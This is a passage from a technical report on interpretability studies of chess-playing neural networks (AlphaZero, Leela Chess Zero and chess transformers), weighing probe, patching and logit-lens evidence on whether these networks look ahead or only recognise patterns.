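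The network has 20 blocks of layers, each ending in 16,384 activations. McGrath and colleagues trained it for a million steps and saved copies along the way. For each concept, block and saved copy, they trained a linear probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others. A penalty kept most of the probe's weights at zero, so it could use only a small part of the activations. As controls, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw input and, separately, on random target values.

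They scored the probes' predictions of numerical concepts by r², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. Early in training, the probes could barely predict Stockfish's total score, but their predictions began to improve substantially after 16,000 steps. From 64,000 steps onward, r² exceeded 0.75 for probes placed after the network's first ten blocks, and it levelled off at about 128,000 steps. Predictions of many other concepts began to improve at around 32,000 steps, when the network's preferred opening moves were also changing quickly.

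For the threats score, by contrast, the probe did best at an early block of well-trainedネットワーク and much worse in later ones. The network may use this information and then discard it, or it may re-encode it in a form that a linear probe can't recover. Even the best r² for threats was fairly low, perhaps because the score combines which threats exist with the weight Stockfish gives each one.

Probes for more specific threats did better. One tested for a concept that McGrath and colleagues call "has_mate_threat", which is true when the opponent could give checkmate immediately if it were their turn. The probe's accuracy kept rising through all the blocks of the trained network. McGrath and colleagues inferred from this that the network considers the opponent's possible moves and their consequences, and that training had produced "at least a single-move lookahead".

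The network's architecture explains part of the rise in accuracy for threats. Each layer combines information only from neighbouring squares, so the network needs several blocks to compute that a bishop in one corner attacks a piece in the opposite corner. McGrath and colleagues also broke the activations down into recurring patterns without choosing concepts beforehand. One pattern in the first block showed diagonal moves of up to three squares, and one in the third block appeared to count how many opposing pieces could move to each square. These patterns describe which moves the current position allows, much like the patterns for legal moves in Othello-GPT. Most patterns in the later blocks remain unexplained.

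### Why these probes don't settle whether the network looks ahead

"has_mate_threat" means that the opponent could give checkmate immediately if the player to move passed. Passing is illegal in chess, so this cannot happen, and the player to move always has a turn in which to try to stop the mate. Whether the threat exists depends on the current position, specifically which squares the opponent attacks, where the king could go, and which defenders could capture or block. As with legal moves in Othello, a program could detect the threat by trying out moves or by matching patterns on the current board, and a probe would give the same result either way.

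Still, a mate threat concerns a possible future move, so a network that used this information to choose its own move would have a weak form of look-ahead. The probe doesn't show that the network uses it. Even if the network does, recognising one dangerous reply involves much less look-ahead than comparing several lines of play.

The same problem affects other concepts, because anything that can be calculated from the position is a function of the input, including facts about the distant future such as whether White can force mate in ten moves. If a probe could read that fact from the activations, it would show that the network had the answer, but not whether the network had calculated the ten moves or recognised a familiar type of position.

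A few of the custom concepts do refer to a later event, because they record whether the next move in the human game was a capture on a particular square. But the network is choosing that move, so a probe could predict the capture from the network's preference for it, and that preference need not involve anything later in the game.

McGrath and colleagues found more suggestive evidence in the probe's mistakes. They looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score, at block 10 of the fully trained network, was most wrong. In 12 of these, the probe's prediction favoured White more than Stockfish's score did, and in all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can leave out a capture like this because Stockfish's search plays out exchanges before applying it. AlphaZero's search may stop mid-exchange, so its network has to account for the coming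 capture.

This is good evidence that the activations reflect what is likely to happen next, but the network could do this without representing the position after the capture. The value head learns from the results of games, and players whose queen is about to be captured usually lose. A network could learn to associate an attacked queen with losing in the same way it learns the value of a bishop.

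McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation, not causation. They considered testing for causation by changing the activations, but warned that this could put the network in an unnatural state and that chess concepts are hard to change one at a time. For example, if a player's queen is shielding the king from attack, removing the queen so that it can't be captured would also put the king in check.

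They did relate concepts to the network's output by predicting v from Stockfish's scores. Material began to matter at 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000. But they calculated these scores from the board, not from the activations, so the result shows that v varies with material but not which internal representation causes this.

They also describe their subject as the "intuitive" side of AlphaZero's chess and leave the MCTS calculations to other work. The study provides strong evidence that the network represents many properties of a position, but it did not test whether the network itself searches.

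### Storing the results of search in a network

AlphaZero's training gives a reason to expect moves that reflect foresight even from a network with no look-ahead. The part of the loss that concerns moves can be rewritten as

−Σ πₐ log pₐ = H(π) + D(π‖p)

H(π) measures how spread out the search's probabilities are, and the network's output doesn't affect it. D(π‖p) measures how far p is from π, and is zero only when they are equal. The best possible network would therefore need only one forward pass to output the probabilities that the search took hundreds of passes to find. The loss depends only on the output, not on how the network computes it.

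The counter game illustrates how much such training can achieve. Suppose a program keeps a table of which piles are winning for the player about to move. At first, the table records only that a player facing an empty pile has lost. In each round of training, the program looks just one move ahead from every pile, uses the table to judge the result, and then updates the table.

| Round | What the program adds to the table |
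|---|---|
| 1 | Piles of 1, 2 and 3 are won, because the player can take everything |
| 2 | A pile of 4 is lost, because every move leaves a won pile |
| 3 | Piles of 5, 6 and 7 are won, because the player can leave 4 |
| 4 | A pile of 8 is lost |
| 5 | Piles of 9, 10 and 11 are won, because the player can leave 8 |

After five rounds, the program has learned that the right opening move from ten counters is to take two. Seeing why requires looking five moves ahead, but the program never looked more than one move ahead. If it also records the best move for each pile, it can play perfectly without looking ahead.

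AlphaZero's training loop works similarly, with a network in place of the table and a much deeper search. Each search starts from estimates that summarise the results of earlier games, so the network can come to reflect consequences that no single search could reach. This is background planning, as described earlier.

But the table has an entry for every pile, while no network can store every chess position, so AlphaZero's network has to produce good moves in positions it has never seen. General patterns may be enough for many of these, but in a sharp position, calculating a few moves ahead could bring p closer to π. AlphaZero's training would therefore reward search inside the network if the network could learn to do it. The Othello network, in contrast, was trained on random games, so finding the best move would not have improved its predictions.

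### Strong chess without a search program

Ratings for AlphaZero with and without MCTS show how much the outside search contributes. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament between several chess programs and tested them on 10,000 puzzles. A program solved a puzzle only if it found the entire sequence of moves.

| Program | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
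|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest transformer | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

AlphaZero's rating was almost 700 points higher with MCTS than with its policy network alone, so the policy network had learned only part of what the search could find.

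Ruoss and colleagues studied how much of a search engine's skill a network could learn by imitation, and the transformer in the table was their main subject. "Amortized" planning means doing the lengthy calculation beforehand, during training. They took 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict the estimates.

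The largest transformer reached a blitz rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, against people on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there. Memorisation can't explain its success with puzzles, because only 1.33 percent of the starting positions had appeared in training. In 2024 this was striking evidence of how much a network could learn from a chess engine that uses search. Others have since trained similar networks, including the one in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), which learned from Stockfish 17.

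"Without search" needs some qualification. The transformer takes a position and one candidate move and predicts the chance of winning. To choose a move, a small program outside the network runs the transformer on every legal move, about 30 in a typical position, and plays the one with the highest prediction. With a value network, the program must also make each legal move and have the network evaluate the resulting position, which is already a search one move deep by the definitions used here.

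Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version that predicts the best move directly, in one forward pass. In a comparison of their smaller networks, this version solved 65.7 percent of puzzles, while the version that rates each move solved 83.3 percent. They attribute most of this gap to the amount of training data, since each position provides one best move but about 30 ratings.

The training data scored every forced mate as 100 percent, so the transformer couldn't distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five, and it sometimes switched between winning plans without completing any of them. In the Lichess games, when the transformer's five best moves all scored above 99 percent, the surrounding program used Stockfish to choose among them. The system rated 2895 therefore sometimes relied on Stockfish's search to finish won games.

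These results don't rule out internal search in the transformer, because Ruoss and colleagues measured how well it plays and did not examine its activations. They point out that a transformer might learn to carry out the repeated steps of a search across its layers, in which case deeper networks could search further. With the total number of parameters held fixed, networks with two layers solved 54.7 percent of puzzles and those with 16 solved 81.3 percent, but 32 layers brought no further gain. Extra layers would help with any calculation that takes several steps, so this result fits internal search and pattern recognition equally well.

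### Concepts taken from lines of play

McGrath and colleagues started from concepts people already had, and left out the search. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues used both AlphaZero's network and its search to look for concepts that human players might not know. They were interested in concepts that motivate plans, and defined a plan as a deliberate sequence of actions that optimises for one or more concepts.

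They ran MCTS on a position and took the line it preferred, along with lines it had explored and judged clearly worse. They then ran the network on each position in these lines and saved the activations. If z⁺ₜ are the activations at step t of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ those at the same step of a worse one, they looked for a direction u, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

u · z⁺ₜ ≥ u · z⁻ₜ for every step t

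Such a direction represents something the preferred line has more of throughout, like active pieces. For plans that aim to prevent something, they reversed the inequality.

This produced many candidate concepts, which the researchers filtered by trying to teach each one to an earlier, weaker copy of the network. The student trained on positions that illustrated the concept, learning to match the final network's move probabilities. They kept a concept only if the student then did better on new positions of the same type, which eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They also removed concepts that human games could account for just as well as AlphaZero's games could.

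Four leading grandmasters then studied puzzles based on the remaining concepts. Before seeing AlphaZero's solutions, they chose its move in 0, 33, 25 and 38 percent of the puzzles. Afterwards, on new puzzles for the same concepts, they chose its move in 42, 58, 42 and 44 percent. All four improved, but each saw only 36 to 48 puzzles in total, and the second set may have been easier.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero's plan starts with a bishop going to g5, where Black can drive it away by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, a square it could have reached in one move. The detour helps White because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. In one of the lines that follow, White gives up the queen for two lesser pieces, which works only because of that exposure. The same sacrifice loses if White plays the bishop straight to e3.

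MCTS found that line, so the example is clear evidence that the complete system plans, but it shows much less about the network. In Schut and colleagues' method, the search program generates the future positions and gives them to the network one at a time, each in its own forward pass. Activations that indicate active pieces in the sixth position of a line therefore describe the position the network has just received. A network with no look-ahead could produce activations that satisfy the inequality. The inequality also doesn't require the concept to grow stronger along the preferred line, so a concept found this way may be an ordinary property of a single position.

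Schut and colleagues tested whether the network uses concepts of this general kind. They took puzzles grouped by familiar strategic themes, found a direction for each theme, and added it to the activations. The network then chose a correct move in a larger share of the puzzles, and the directions that identified their theme most reliably helped most. The experiment provides the causal evidence that the earlier probes lacked, but only for human themes, not for the newly discovered concepts. It doesn't show whether a theme affects the choice of move through predicted future positions or directly, as a feature of the current position.

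The teaching experiment also shows how a network can learn the first move of a plan without being shown the rest. The student trained on positions and move probabilities but no lines of play, and it still learned to choose more of the first moves of AlphaZero's plans. To find the plan itself inside a network, researchers would have to give the network only the starting position and look for the later moves in its activations. Jenner and colleagues did this with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design.

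## Leela Chess Zero: future moves that influence the present choice

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) normally combines a neural network with MCTS, as AlphaZero does. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search, so any look-ahead they found had to happen within a single forward pass. They focused on the policy output and found similar results for the value output. Like AlphaZero's network, Leela's was trained to match search results, which came from an earlier version of Leela. A slightly smaller Leela network, playing on Lichess with its policy output alone, reached a rating above 2600.

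The network is a transformer with 15 layers. It treats the 64 squares of the board much as a language model treats words, so each square has its own 768 activations at every layer, and attention heads move information between squares. The network scores a move using only the final activations of two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on, which is called the target square. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the middle layers also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve, so they looked for it there.

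### Choosing the puzzles

They started with 900,000 chess puzzles from Lichess. Each has one winning first move, and the database lists the best line of play for both sides, which is at least three moves long. In this literature, a "move" is one player's turn, so the third move is the puzzle solver's second.

Simple patterns are enough to solve many chess puzzles, so Jenner and colleagues discarded every puzzle that a much weaker Leela network could solve. The weak network has 390,000 parameters, compared with 109 million in the full one. They kept a puzzle only if the weak network gave the winning move a probability of at most 5 or 10 percent (accounts of the cutoff differ). The weak network also had to find the opponent's reply easily, because the third move would otherwise depend on an unpredictable reply.

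Finally, Leela itself had to give each of the solver's moves a probability of at least 50 percent. When Leela fails a puzzle, its activations might represent any of many wrong lines, and the researchers wouldn't know which one to look for. About 22,500 puzzles, 2.5 percent of the original set, passed all these tests.

The filtering favoured sacrifices. In 83 percent of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47 percent of the original set, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures the piece that has just moved there.

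### One puzzle, followed through the network

In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, giving check to the black king on h8. Black's only reply is to take the knight with the pawn on h7. This opens the file in front of the king, and White checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. If Leela chooses the knight move by looking ahead, its activations for h4 should affect that choice, even though h4 is still empty.

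Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which required a second version of each position. They generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving some other piece. They kept a candidate only if it reduced Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10 percent while barely changing the weak network's estimate of that move. They also rejected changes that clearly improved the player's position, because these often just made some other move more attractive. Of the remaining candidates, they chose the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least. The difference between the two positions therefore affected Leela's choice of move much more than the weak network's. In the knight puzzle, the change was on h6, a square that the rook's check from h4 has to cross.

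They then ran Leela on the original position, replacing the activations of one square at one layer with those from the altered position. In the early layers h6 had the largest effect, because the two inputs differed there. In the middle layers h4 had the largest effect, and in the late layers g6 did, because the network computes the knight move's score partly from that square. Since h4 is the same in both positions, its effect in the middle layers must come from information that earlier layers moved there.

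The same pattern held on average across the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured each effect by the fall in the log odds of the correct move, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. At layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. They used a demanding comparison, the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. That effect averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50 percent to about 37 percent.

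Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same knight puzzle with a different method, switching off every layer after a chosen point and computing the move probabilities from the remaining layers. At first the most probable move was a queen check on g8. Through the middle layers, up to layer 8, it was a rook move to c4, which attacks Black's queen. The knight sacrifice became the most probable move at layer 9 with only 14.7 percent, reached 53.1 percent at layer 12, dipped, and ended at 70.7 percent. Its probability therefore rose in about the same layers where, across the puzzles, the third move's target square had its strongest influence.

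### How information reaches the first move

For activations on h4 to affect the knight move's score, information has to move from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the network's 360 attention heads one at a time and found that head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other. A head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares, that control how much information one square receives from the other. In 29.8 percent of the puzzles, the largest weight in L12H12 was the one for information moving from the third move's target square to the first move's target square.

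Setting only this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent. Removing the other 4,095 weights of the same head together had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights, so it is remarkable that one of them can matter this much, and that it is the one that should matter under the look-ahead hypothesis.

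In most puzzles, though, removing the weight did less damage. Some of these positions may not need look-ahead, and in others the information may take another route. Sandmann and colleagues found evidence of such a route. They tested positions where the correct move leads at the second-to-last layer but not in the final output, and where patching had shown that the third move's square matters. When they removed the weight in L12H12, the correct move lost its lead in 29.9 percent of these positions, compared with 9.8 percent when they removed all the head's other weights. When they also removed the corresponding weight in a second head, L13H3, the figure rose to 44.4 percent, compared with 7.5 percent for a similar control. Both results are lower bounds on how often the lead depends on look-ahead, because there may be further routes.

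Jenner and colleagues also looked for evidence that the network computes what a piece would do after a future move. They identified 22 attention heads whose attention follows knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. If Leela's computation includes the effects of a future rook move to h4, rook heads should carry information out of h4 before a rook is there.

To test this, they blocked information from leaving the third move's target square through the heads for the piece that would land there. They left the connection to that piece's present square intact so that the network could still represent the move. They used only puzzles whose lines continue beyond the third move, so that there were further consequences to work out. In 60 percent of these puzzles, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other pieces, or choosing a random square instead,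 had little effect.

This is the closest the study comes to finding a transition model, because the important connections match the moves of a piece that isn't on the square yet. But the evidence is indirect, because the same heads probably have simpler functions too, and blocking them may also remove facts about the present position, such as whether the rook can safely move to h4.

### Reading the third move with a probe

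The third experiment used a probe modelled on L12H12. If h(y) stands for the activations on square y, and t₁ and t₃ are the target squares of the first and third moves, the probe's prediction is

Pr(t₃ = y) ∝ exp[(U h(y)) · (V h(t₁))]

where U and V are matrices learned from 70 percent of the puzzles. The probe compares every square with the first move's target and gives the highest probability to the square that fits best. A second probe of the same form then finds the square from which the piece will come. On the remaining puzzles, accuracy reached 92 percent after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15 percent on a copy of Leela with random weights. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiment on 23,601 solved puzzles, they obtained 90 percent.

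A probe that reads a move two turns ahead is not by itself direct evidence of look-ahead. In a puzzle with a single best line, the present position determines the third move, so the network could have learned which features of a position go with which follow-up moves instead of playing out the line. For instance, it might have learned that h4 is a key square when the enemy king is on h8 behind its own pawn and a rook can reach the h-file. Its activations would then mark h4 without representing the position after the knight and the pawn have moved.

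The low score on the random network shows that Leela's trained layers compute much of the information about the future move, but not how they compute it or whether Leela uses it to choose the present move. The network could select the knight sacrifice for other reasons and mark h4 as a by-product, just as the smallest Othello network represented the board in a readable form but didn't use it to make predictions.

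Changing the activations on the third move's target square changes the network's present choice, and so does cutting the connection from that square to the first move's target, so the network uses the information there. Together with the probe results, this is good evidence of look-ahead. It is less clear how the network obtained that information, since a network that recognised the whole sacrifice as a familiar pattern would also need to check h4.

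### What the three experiments leave open

Each experiment follows a single line of play, so none tests whether Leela compares that line with others. In a blog post about the study, Jenner describes a network that could produce these results without comparing lines. It would examine one promising line and, if that line failed, fall back on a move that looked safe. This would be look-ahead but arguably not search. Jenner strongly suspected that Leela does sometimes compare lines, but had only anecdotal evidence.

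The causal evidence also doesn't show that the network uses the opponent's reply. Judging a sacrifice requires considering how the opponent will respond, yet patching the target square of the second move, which is the opponent's reply, had little effect, even in puzzles where this square differs from the first move's target. Because of how the researchers chose the puzzles, the replies may have been too obvious to matter. The measurement may also be badly suited to detecting the use of replies. If an intervention erased Black's best reply from the network's activations, White's first move would look no worse than before and might look better, so the log odds of the correct move would not fall even if the network had been using the reply.

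It is also unclear how often Leela looks ahead. The puzzles are a small set chosen to be difficult, and Jenner reports that the same mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions. Even in the puzzles, the effects were generally weaker when the first two moves landed on different squares. In those cases, the special weight in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other weights combined. The strongest evidence therefore concerns positions where Leela sacrifices a piece and the opponent immediately captures it. Much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in quieter positions, and it may make many of those decisions without looking ahead.

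### Longer lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, which are the solver's third and fourth moves. The seven-move puzzles came from a new set of about 2,200. Cruz grouped the puzzles by which moves land on the same square, because averaging over all puzzles had hidden large differences between these groups.

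Patching the fifth move's target square affected the first move in most groups. The effect was strongest when the opponent's fourth move captured a piece that the solver had just moved as a sacrifice. It was weak when the fifth move captured the piece that the opponent had just moved. Cruz found a similar ordering for the third move. In some groups, L12H12 also carried information directly from the fifth move's target to the first's. The network therefore seems to use some of the same mechanisms at different distances into the future, which would be surprising if it had learned a separate rule for each distance. There are exceptions, though. L12H12 mattered most in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, was more active in other lines.

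The evidence for the seventh move is much weaker. Patching its square usually had a small effect, and a probe for it did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead. "Up to seven moves ahead" is therefore best read as the furthest Cruz could detect any signal, not as how far Leela routinely calculates.

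Cruz also trained probes that predicted the opponent's moves with high accuracy, although patching the squares of those moves still had little effect. The probes' accuracy makes it less likely that the network leaves out the opponent's moves, but as explained above, a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses them.

### Alternative lines

The more important question for planning is whether Leela compares alternatives. Cruz looked for positions in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 percent and was confident about how play would continue after either. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares so that patching could tell them apart, and Cruz excluded puzzles whose best line ended in checkmate. Of about 4 million puzzles, only 609 qualified. Each group for which Cruz plots results contains 36 to 111 puzzles.

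With the two lines labeled A and B, patching the target of B's first move consistently made the network more likely to choose A. Patching the target of B's third move often did too, and the same was true with the lines reversed. L12H12 carried information from the third move to the first within each line, with no significant exchange between the lines.

These results extend Jenner and colleagues' findings from one future to two, but they don't show that the network weighs one line against the other internally. The policy output turns each move's score z into a probability, and the probabilities must add up to one. The log odds of A's first move are

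z(A) − log Σ exp z(m)

where the sum runs over all the other moves m, including B's first move. If an intervention lowers B's score, the log odds of A rise even when A's score hasn't changed. Cruz's result is therefore what one would expect if the network scored the two moves separately and compared them only in this last step.

Scoring moves separately doesn't rule out search, since the searching program in the counter game also evaluates each move by itself and then picks the best. Its procedure compares futures because each score indicates whether the move leads to a win or a loss. Cruz's interventions disturb the activations on a future square but don't isolate a predicted result, so they can't establish that Leela's scores work this way. Testing this would require changing the predicted outcome of line B from good to bad, as in the counter game, and checking whether the choice shifts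 to A. Cruz acknowledges that the study can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

Later work on a newer Leela network, BT4, supports the view that the network scores moves side by side. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's computation into many small components that each respond to a particular pattern. For the two most probable moves in a position, they found the 100 components that most influenced each. The two sets overlapped by 7 percent on average, and by 1.6 percent when the network clearly preferred one move. In positions with a clear preference, switching off a component changed later components serving the same move by an average of 67 percent, but those serving the other move by only about 2 percent. Lin, Jin and colleagues call this "parallel reasoning". It is consistent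 with the way the network reads each move's score from that move's own squares, and it suggests that one line has little effect on the evaluation of another before the end of the computation.

In one position the researchers examined, BT4's move probabilities clearly didn't follow the outcomes. White could give checkmate at once with the queen, but BT4 gave this move 28.8 percent and a pawn capture 35.8 percent. A program that ranked moves by where they lead would have put the checkmate first. When the researchers removed a white pawn on g2 that seemed irrelevant to the mate, the checkmate's probability rose to 91.7 percent. They traced the original low probability to components that give too much weight to defence, including whether White's queen was protected, which doesn't matter once the game is over.

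## Whether Leela calculates or recognises patterns, and why it discards some correct moves

The experiments on Leela show that its choice of move depends on squares where pieces will land later, but they don't show how the network works out which squares matter. In *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, p.b. argued that Leela may only have learned to recognise tactics that span several moves.

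The knight sacrifice on g6 shows how a network could choose a move by recognising patterns. It might first learn that the knight move is often good when the enemy king is on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. This rule would sometimes be wrong, and training would teach the network the exceptions. For instance, a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the rook's check, and a black knight on g2 guards h4. After learning enough exceptions, the network would predict the sacrifice accurately without working through the moves that follow.

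Such a network would also need to check h4, so the patching results of Jenner and colleagues fit both explanations. The explanations predict different behaviour in unfamiliar positions. A network that plays out the line could use what it has learned about bishops in general to reject the sacrifice, even if no training example had a bishop on d2, whereas one that matches patterns would need to have been trained on that exception or something close to it.

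### A test on composed problems

To test whether Leela calculates or recognises patterns, p.b. compared its policy and value outputs. If the policy output picks the first move of a forced mate because the network has calculated the mate, the value output should give a high chance of winning. If the policy output picks the move only because it fits a familiar pattern, the value output could still give a low chance of winning.

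The test used composed chess problems rather than positions from games. Composers try to make the solution hard to guess, and their positions look unlike those in Leela's training data, so stored patterns should help less. p.b. took 193,704 problems from a German chess composition association's website, removed those with invented rules, and checked the solutions of the rest with Stockfish. That left 54,424. In many of these, White was winning easily and the only difficulty was winning quickly, which Leela had not been trained to do. Only 1,895 had a single winning move, and 1,274 of those were forced mates in fewer than ten moves.

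Leela chose the winning first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems. It found longer mates more often than shorter ones, whereas people and search programs find longer mates harder. In mating problems, its estimated chance of winning was about 40 percent when it chose the right move, whatever the length of the mate, and about 30 percent when it missed the move. The estimate fell to roughly zero when White was far enough behind in material, even in problems where Leela had chosen the winning move, although a player who had calculated a forced mate would ignore the material.

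The finding about length is hard to interpret. The composer of a short problem has few later moves to make beautiful, so p.b. suspects that short problems have more surprising first moves. If so, calculation could have helped Leela with the short mates while the surprising first moves hurt it. Leela also couldn't be expected to calculate the longest mates, since Cruz found hardly any signal beyond the solver's fourth move. The low chances of winning are better evidence that Leela often picked the right move without working out the mate.

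Jenner agreed with much of this but suggested, in a reply to the post, that the problems were so hard that Leela often got the first move right by luck, because it happened to look natural. Jenner and colleagues had used their weak network to filter out such cases. Jenner predicted that if p.b.'s problems contained many lucky solutions, the weak network should give the winning moves a fair amount of probability, and Leela should be less confident than on the filtered puzzles and often get later moves wrong. The look-ahead experiments should also show smaller effects. Jenner offered to test these predictions on the composed problems.

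p.b. had considered filtering with a weaker network but expected critics to object that the selection was adversarial: it would pick out puzzles that small transformers fail and then show that a bigger transformer fails them too. Both ways of choosing puzzles limit what the results show. Filtering favours positions in which look-ahead should matter most, while composed problems are unlike the positions Leela normally plays.

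p.b. eventually accepted that the results would also fit a mixture of pattern recognition and occasionally helpful look-ahead, but still thought they ruled out calculation as a substantial part of Leela's skill. Jenner objected to this conclusion, which is too strong to draw from problems chosen for their strangeness. However, Jenner conceded that look-ahead may account for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns.

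### Between a lookup table and a tree search

The two also disagreed about whether there is a clear difference. Jenner imagines a spectrum with a lookup table at one end, like the first program in the counter game, and a tree search that uses no rules of thumb at the other. Leela is far from both ends, and Jenner finds it hard to say more precisely where it belongs.

There is no obvious point at which recognising patterns becomes calculating. In the case of the blocked checkmate, a network might learn from one example that a bishop on h6 can stop a rook giving mate from h4. It might apply this only to those squares, or also when the rook is on h3. It might apply it to every file, to mates by other pieces, or even to attacks on a queen instead of a king. Each of these rules is more general than the last. In the comments on the blog post by Jenner and colleagues, Jenner argued that some of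 Leela's machinery is fairly general, mainly because the same attention heads do similar work in many positions.

For p.b., every version in that list is still pattern recognition. Calculating, in p.b.'s sense, means following the moves and examining the position they lead to, which works even for combinations nobody has seen before. p.b. also expects a turning point along the spectrum. A pattern recogniser improves by storing more knowledge, but a search program needs less of it, so a network that learned to search should at some point replace much of its stored knowledge with a general procedure. Small networks do something like this on toy tasks, but p.b. doubts that Leela has. Jenner would also place Leela short of such a turning point, but doubts that one exists, because any step away from a lookup table already reduces what a network has to store.

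Part of the disagreement is about words. A network that checks whether its rook can reach h4 before choosing the sacrifice is looking ahead by this report's definition, even if it learned the check as part of a pattern. p.b. was arguing mainly against the idea that Leela searches, which Jenner and colleagues had not claimed, so the evidence from the two sides conflicts less than the title of p.b.'s post suggests.

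p.b. did propose an experiment that could separate the two explanations. A network would learn both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced mate. The researchers would remove one tactical theme from the examples for predicting mates but keep it in the examples for choosing moves. A network that plays out its own moves could still discover that they end in mate, while one that relies on learned patterns would have no example connecting this theme with mate. Jenner thought the result would depend on the details. If both outputs shared most of the network's computation, a narrow theme might carry over without any calculation.

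Another chess transformer could handle kinds of positions it had never seen, up to a point. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* trained the network without any positions in which one side had more pieces of one type than it starts with, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. On puzzles containing such positions, the network found the complete solution 54.7 percent of the time, compared with 58.8 percent on ordinary puzzles. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2 percent of its moves were legal but only 2 percent were Stockfish's first choice. However, a third queen can take part in familiar tactics, so the paper did not run the test p.b. proposed, which was to withhold a tactical theme.

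In *38.3*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2024), Jenner discussed a small unpublished experiment that bears more directly on search. His team set up a few positions in which either of two first moves started a winning sequence. When they disrupted one of the moves inside Leela, its value output still indicated a win. When they disrupted both, the estimate fell by more than the two separate effects combined. Leela's evaluation therefore seemed to depend on whether at least one of the routes worked, which is how a search program would combine them. But two pattern detectors feeding into the same output would behave the same way, and the team never found a way to run the test on many puzzles.

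### Solutions that appear in the middle of the network

All of the evidence for look-ahead described so far comes from puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann and colleagues looked at puzzles where it fails, using the logit lens, the method used to trace the knight sacrifice through the layers. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens for language models in 2020. Each layer of a transformer adds its contribution to a running total of activations, and the part of the network that produces the output normally reads the total after the last layer. The logit lens applies that part to an earlier total to get a provisional output. Leela also rescales its activations within every layer, so Sandmann and colleagues set the later layers' contributions to zero but kept their rescalings.

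To test whether these provisional moves were meaningful, the researchers had Leela play complete games using the moves from one layer at a time. Its rating was 993 after layer 5, 1082 after layer 10, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 after the final layer (the 15 layers are numbered 0 to 14). The provisional moves are therefore far from random. They are the moves Leela would choose if its remaining layers contributed nothing, not decisions that it makes and then revises.

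In 8,648 puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues call "forgotten puzzles", Leela ranked the correct first move highest at some earlier layer but not in its final output. As in the original study, they included only puzzles that the weak network failed. Leela also had to give each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50 percent once the earlier moves had been played. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3 percent Leela chose a quiet move instead. About a fifth were mates in two, which even very short calculation should solve.

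In one of these, Black can give up the queen on b1 with check. White recaptures, and a rook gives mate on a1. The queen move led from layer 8 onward and reached 57.0 percent at layer 13, but in the final output it had 36.0 percent, just behind a losing pawn move to b5 with 36.1 percent.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on these puzzles and found the same signals, though weaker. A probe could read the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles. They counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's target square had a larger effect than 95 percent of patches on random squares. By this standard, it was present in 85.9 percent of the puzzles where they could run the test.

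They conclude that the look-ahead mechanism works normally in forgotten puzzles and that something else overrides its solution. The evidence supports this for some puzzles, but not clearly for all. Look-ahead can be present without being the reason the correct move leads. When two of the connections that carry it were cut, as described earlier, the correct move usually still led, though look-ahead may have travelled by other routes in some of these cases. In the queen sacrifice, the correct move already had 62.9 percent after the first layer, much too early for look-ahead signals to have contributed. The early layers favour captures, and the queen move is a capture. In other puzzles too, an earlier layer may have favoured the solution simply because it was a check or a capture.

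### A learned preference for safe play

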